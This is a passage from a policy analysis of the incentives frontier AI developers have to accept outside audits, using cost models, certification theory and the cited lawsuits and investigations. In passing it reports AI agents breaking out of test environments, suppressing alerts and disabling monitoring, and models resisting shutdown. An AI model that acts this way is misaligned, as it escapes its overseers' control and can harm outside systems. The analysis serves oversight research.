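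The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI's account is true. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Apollo must also involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches, so someone with a complaint can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. The clear disclosure rules that Homewood and colleagues recommend would help employees know what they can say and make real leaks easier to identify.

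### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so an examiner who works there every day can notice a dangerous practice before it harms the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference between METR and American bank examiners is legal power. The examiners work for government agencies that can demand a bank's records, order it to change its practices and fine it. A bank that dislikes the findings can't end the examination. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. If it found that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the company and the public but couldn't delay the release.

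Bank regulators also have more staff. Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access would each receive as many documents as an employee does, and would spend much of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to none and wants the team to grow as models become more capable.

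METR can publish its conclusions, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential. Customers, investors and legislators can then put pressure on Anthropic, even though METR can't. METR's right to dispute redactions is especially important because publicity is its main means of getting a problem fixed.

Legal powers also don't help if officials hesitate to use them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator backed by a regulator would be in a stronger position than METR is now, provided the regulator acted on the evaluator's warnings.

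## Whether these incentives would move a frontier AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in even though no regulator had promised them lower penalties or early rulings. But neither company gave its evaluators the power to delay a release. A more demanding audit would be a greater burden on a developer, so the developer may want something in return.

### The participation condition

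A developer that cares only about money volunteers for an audit if

*p* × *s* × *F* + *G* > *A* + *D* + *L* + *W*

The left side is what the company gains in a year, and the right side is what it loses:

- *p* is the chance of a fine or a court award, *F* is its size, and *s* is the share of it that the audit would save.
- *G* is the gain with customers, investors and insurers.
- *A* is the auditor's fee and the company's staff time.
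- *D* is the cost of delaying a release.
- *L* is the average cost of secrets that leak through the audit.
- *W* is the average legal cost of written findings, which a plaintiff or regulator could use against the company.

An invented developer has revenue of $50 billion a year. (OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached that level by October, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).) The largest fine it could face is $1.5 billion, which is 3% of revenue, the ceiling in the EU's AI Act. A good audit would halve the fine, saving $750 million. The audit costs $30 million and delays a new model by a week. The model is expected to earn $5 billion a year, so the delay costs about $96 million. The other terms are set to zero for now.

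If the chance of a fine is 2%, the audit saves an average of $15 million and costs $126 million, so the developer declines. At 20% it saves $150 million, and the developer joins. The break-even point is 126 ÷ 750, or about 17%.

Brundage and colleagues put the fee for a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more, so most of the $30 million would be staff time. Homewood and colleagues expect managers to negotiate the terms, employees to give interviews, and lawyers to supervise what the reviewers see. The review takes longer if the records are scattered across several teams.

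The break-even point changes a great deal with the other costs.

| Change to the example | Total cost | Chance of a fine at which the audit pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $126 million | 17% |
| No delay | $30 million | 4% |
| Two weeks' delay | $222 million | 30% |
| Eight weeks' delay | $798 million | Never |
| A 1% chance of leaking secrets worth $2 billion | $146 million | 19% |
| A 5% chance of the same leak | $226 million | 30% |
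| A 10% chance of a finding that adds $500 million to a court award | $176 million | 23% |

Leaks through reviewers do happen. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

Delay makes the biggest difference, which may help explain the terms developers have accepted so far. METR takes no money from Anthropic and can't delay a release, so Anthropic mostly gives up staff time and risks leaks. With the example's figures, a 4% chance of a fine would justify such a review. An auditor who could hold up a launch for eight weeks would cost more than the audit could save, even if the fine were certain. Yet holding back a dangerous model is one of the main ways an audit could protect the public.

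The 50% reduction in the fine is the most doubtful figure, because the European Commission has never said how much signing its code would reduce a penalty. If the audit reduced the fine by only 10%, the developer would volunteer only if its chance of being fined were at least 84%. An audit could also make a fine more likely by uncovering violations the regulator would have missed. If it raised the chance from 2% to 5%, the expected fine would rise from $30 million to $37.5 million, even with the 50% reduction.

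### Agreements made under a threat

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied this kind of decision in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a polluter can agree with a regulator to reduce its pollution, or refuse and risk a law that forces it to. The polluter accepts any agreement that costs it less than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law passes. The regulator accepts any agreement that is at least as good for the public as waiting to see whether the law passes.

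A polluting company and the state can usually both gain from an agreement, because the company can cut pollution more cheaply when it chooses its own methods, and the state avoids the cost of legislating. But the agreement may be weak, since how much the company has to do depends on how likely legislation is and which side has more bargaining power.

If compulsory audits would cost a developer $200 million a year and Congress had a 30% chance of requiring them, the developer would accept a voluntary audit that cost up to $60 million a year. If the chance fell to 5%, its limit would fall to $10 million. The government would also have less reason to hold out for a strict audit, because the likely alternative would be no audit. The White House accord, which doesn't define who the auditors are and keeps their reports private, is roughly what this model predicts when legislation seems unlikely.

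In the model, an agreement removes the threat. No single agreement does this for an AI developer, which could sign the accord and still be subject to the Illinois law, sued in California or fined in Europe.

The basic model also has one polluter, while a federal law would cover several developers. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer pays the whole cost of its own audit but can still face a stricter law because of a competitor's accident, so each company would prefer that the others satisfy Congress.

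### When silence is bad news

The theory that market pressure could lead every sound company to buy an audit comes from two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both are about a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it.

Suppose good safety controls add between $0 and $100 million to a developer's value, with developers spread evenly over that range, and investors can't tell whose controls are better. Investors would add the average, $50 million, to the value of any developer that says nothing. Every developer whose controls are worth more than that would prove it. The remaining developers' controls would then be worth $25 million on average, so those above $25 million would prove it too. This continues until only the developers with the worst controls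 stay silent.

If proof costs money, the process stops earlier. When every developer whose controls are worth less than *t* stays silent, investors value the silent developers' controls at *t*/2. A developer whose controls are worth exactly *t* gains *t*/2 by proving it, so it will do so only if *t*/2 is more than the cost. If an audit costs $15 million, every developer whose controls are worth less than $30 million stays silent. If it costs $50 million or more, every developer stays silent, and investors learn nothing from the silence.

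Cost is only one obstacle in AI. Investors must also know that a silent developer could have proved its controls work. Without an accepted standard, a developer can plausibly say that no meaningful audit exists yet. Investors and customers must also care about what the audit measures. They care about losses that reach them, but a developer's worst failures could mainly hurt other people. Even in financial reporting, where the standard is settled and investors bear the losses, most companies that could skip the control audit did so.

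### Certifiers who reveal little

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows that an honest certifier may choose to tell the public almost nothing. Suppose the same developers can go to only one certifier, which announces that it will certify every developer that pays and publish no details. Investors value a certified developer's controls at the average, $50 million. They assume a developer without a certificate has the worst controls, which they value at nothing. Every developer will therefore pay nearly $50 million for a certificate that doesn't distinguish it from the others.

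If the certifier instead published each developer's true quality, its most profitable fee would be $25 million, and the weaker half of developers wouldn't pay it. The certifier would earn an average of $12.5 million across all developers, including those that don't pay, which is a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can solve this problem, because a good developer would go to a certifier that published more. In Gujarat, competition seemed to make it worse. Lizzeri assumed that everyone can see each certifier's reporting rule and trusts the certifier to follow it, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could invent readings and nobody routinely checked them. More auditors would therefore help only if investors and regulators could tell which ones were strict.

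Under the accord, a developer can announce that it has an auditor and keep the report private, which is close to the uninformative certificate in Lizzeri's model. An evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, has no financial reason to hide what it finds.

### Early certainty and fewer inspections

A tax authority can tell a manufacturer in advance whether its research credit is valid because tax law determines the answer, even if a court has to decide it. The answer stays valid because the production line doesn't change much after the company describes it.

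AI safety has no agreed standard that would give such an answer. Anthropic told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An official who approved a release in advance would be making the same judgement with less information. The approval might also become worthless a month later if someone found a new way round the safeguards.

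A regulator could more easily offer certainty about procedure. For example, Illinois could confirm in advance that a particular auditor and audit scope would satisfy its law. This would spare a developer the risk of paying for an audit that the state later rejected, but it wouldn't protect the developer if its model caused harm.

American developers generally don't need permission to release a model, so early approval saves them no time. If Congress required approval before release, a promise to decide on audited companies' models a week sooner would be worth $96 million to the developer in the example.

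Fewer inspections are an even weaker offer, because American agencies don't routinely inspect AI developers. A state could exempt audited companies from inspections only if it first set up an inspection program, which voluntary audits were supposed to make unnecessary.

Developers face investigations after incidents, and a regulator can't sensibly promise to waive them. OSHA, for example, still inspects members of its voluntary programme after a death. But a regulator might promise a faster investigation, because an audited developer would already have organised its records and tested its controls.

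### Cheaper capital

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 from its first public share sale and related private placements, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that valuation, cheaper capital could be worth more than any reward a regulator has offered. If an audit lowered the annual return that shareholders demand by 0.01 percentage points, the company would save about $150 million a year, enough to pay for the audit in the example. Lenders charged companies with weak financial controls 0.28 percentage points more, which is 28 times that reduction.

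Weak financial controls make a company's reported profits less reliable, and lenders use those profits to judge whether it can repay. Safety controls are less directly linked to a lender's losses. A saving of a hundredth of a point would also be impossible to see in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it on the same day. A finance director therefore couldn't show the board that an audit had paid for itself.

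The share sale doesn't clearly show whether investors value outside review. Anthropic had promised evaluators employee-level access two months earlier, so strong demand might partly reflect that promise. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, had raised $75 billion in June, before the White House accord. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so those businesses may have attracted its investors.

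Investors knew about the dangers. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these included models that resist being shut down and new models that arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. Investors still paid more than the company's target price. They may have judged the risks acceptable, or thought that the worst ones would ruin them whether or not they held the shares.

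OpenAI isn't planning to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). That gives it time to have an audit and fix what the auditor finds. An audit just before the share sale would be riskier, because a company selling shares has to tell investors about serious problems it knows of.

### Protection from lawsuits

A state could cap the damages that an audited developer owes, or tell courts to presume that it took reasonable care. For the largest disasters, this would give developers little reason to accept audits, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, which averages $10 billion a year. A developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most $1.5 trillion, which averages $1.5 billion a year. Other people would bear the remaining $8.5 billion whatever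 the law said, so the developer gains nothing from being excused from it.

By the same figures, shareholders have a reason to want an audit even without a reward. An audit that cut the chance of disaster by a tenth would save them an average of $150 million a year, more than the $126 million it costs. If it cut the chance by a hundredth, it would save only $15 million. Nobody has measured how much audits reduce such risks, so a developer can't know which figure is closer to the truth.

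Legal protection is worth most to a company in lawsuits it could afford to lose, such as a claim from a business that its AI agents had hacked. But the prospect of paying full damages in these cases gives the company a reason to be careful. Generous protection would weaken that reason, as the immunity once proposed in SB 813 would have done.

### Customers and insurers

Unlike the other rewards, demand from customers doesn't depend on a government. If an audit helped the example developer win contracts that added $100 million a year in profit, the net cost would fall to $26 million. A 3.5% chance of a fine would then be enough to make it volunteer.

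SOC 2 reports already cover the protection of customers' data, but the summer's incidents gave customers another concern, that an agent which breaks out of a test environment might also exceed its permissions inside their systems. When customers ask how the developer detects and stops such an agent, the answer also matters to the public.

Insurers can't yet exert much pressure, because they can't reward an audit with a lower premium where they don't offer cover. Anthropic's IPO filing says the company may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

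According to the article, AI insurance is likely to develop as cyber insurance did. Ordinary policies at first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded cyberattacks, and eventually a separate market appeared. Insurers are already writing AI exclusions and selling some specialised policies, so demand for audits could grow as these policies become more common. Cyber insurers' checks are light, however, which suggests that this growth could take years.

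### The suit against OpenAI and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer had identified.

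California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the return of any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

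The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each case as one violation, the penalty for 80 of them would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. To reach the $1.5 billion in the example, a court would have to find 600,000 violations, perhaps by counting each customer who read a misleading statement. A court order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost far more than the penalties, because it could delay releases.

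The suit also shows that a company's written findings can be used against it. The complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including a report that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The 80 cases also came from OpenAI. Another developer could conclude that it should keep fewer records and avoid outsiders who write reports.

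But staying silent also carries legal risk. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered and said the known attacks might be only a small part of the problem. Because the state accuses OpenAI of deception, a developer has a reason to get its safety claims checked before publishing them. It could also protect itself by promising less, which would be worse for the public.

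The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is a threat to more companies. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

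The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of unfair or deceptive conduct, but it can impose an order that lasts for years, and a company that breaks the order can be fined. In 2011 Google and Facebook settled privacy cases by accepting outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A developer that expected a similar order might prefer to choose its own auditor and the audit's scope now, particularly if it thought an existing audit would persuade the FTC to ask for less.

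There is no sign so far that outside review earns a developer gentler treatment. Anthropic has given an evaluator more access than OpenAI has given, yet by late October it was the only company to which the FTC had confirmed sending demands for testimony. Anthropic's political disputes with the administration may explain this better than its controls do. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating METR. If investigators can demand an evaluator's files, developers have another reason to limit what they share with evaluators.

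OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on the day California sued. ITPro interprets the agreements as a response to political pressure, though the OpenAI statement it quotes mentions only the White House accord. Such agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the suit can't have caused them. The investigation behind the suit, which included a subpoena earlier in the autumn, might have contributed.

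These cases make penalties more likely than they were a year ago, but they don't tie lower penalties to an audit. In the tax programmes, the same authority threatens companies with audits and offers them relief. In California, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits while another agency approves the auditors, and neither has promised audited developers a lower penalty. An attorney general could change that by publishing a policy like the EPA's, with reduced penalties for developers that find, report and repair their own failures. Enforcement would then give developers a reason to volunteer, and the policy would reduce the legal risk of writing findings down.

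### Which developers would stay out

Developers with poor controls have the most to fear from written findings, so they would probably stay out, just as companies with many doubtful claims seem to avoid the American tax programme. They are also more likely to be fined, which gives them a reason to join, but they would volunteer only if they thought they could fix their faults before the auditor reported them.

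Small developers face a different problem because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some costs of a review don't shrink with the company. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with €200 million in revenue is €15 million. If the developer had a 20% chance of that fine and an audit would halve it, the audit would save €1.5 million on average. That might cover the auditor's fee but not the staff time or any delay. The shortfall matters if a small developer can build a dangerous model cheaply, for example by copying methods that larger companies spent years developing.

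Many foreign developers have little reason to care about American rewards. A Chinese company with few assets in the United States or Europe may doubt that either could collect a large fine. Its government might also forbid it to show model weights to a foreign auditor, just as the US government would object to a Chinese auditor inside OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues say that incentives for audits have to reach all frontier developers, including those abroad, but a promise of better treatment in a California court can't reach them all.

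Access to chips or markets might persuade a frontier AI developer to accept outside verification. By 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to outside reviews of whether it follows its safety framework, according to Homewood and colleagues. G42 needs American permission to buy the most advanced chips, which gives it a reason to reassure Washington, though this may not be why it made the commitment. It would be harder to offer Chinese companies the same incentive while the United States is trying to limit their access to chips.

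Developers of open-weight models, which publish the weights for anyone to download, have mixed incentives to accept an audit. They needn't worry that an auditor will leak weights they plan to release anyway, although they may still want to protect their training data and methods. But many users never sign a contract with the developer, so fewer customers can demand an audit. The auditor can check the tests and the decision to release, but not how people use their own copies, and users can remove the safeguards after the audit. The developer also can't recall a released model if a later audit finds a fault. An audit would therefore be most useful before release, when delay is most expensive.

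Each developer that doesn't volunteer for an audit makes volunteering more expensive for the others. Anthropic warns in its filing that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Suppose $60 million of the example's $96 million delay cost comes from customers who switch to a competitor during the week. If every competitor also had to wait for its auditor, the developer would keep those customers. The audit's total cost would fall to $66 million, and about a 9% chance of a fine would be enough to justify it, down from 17%.
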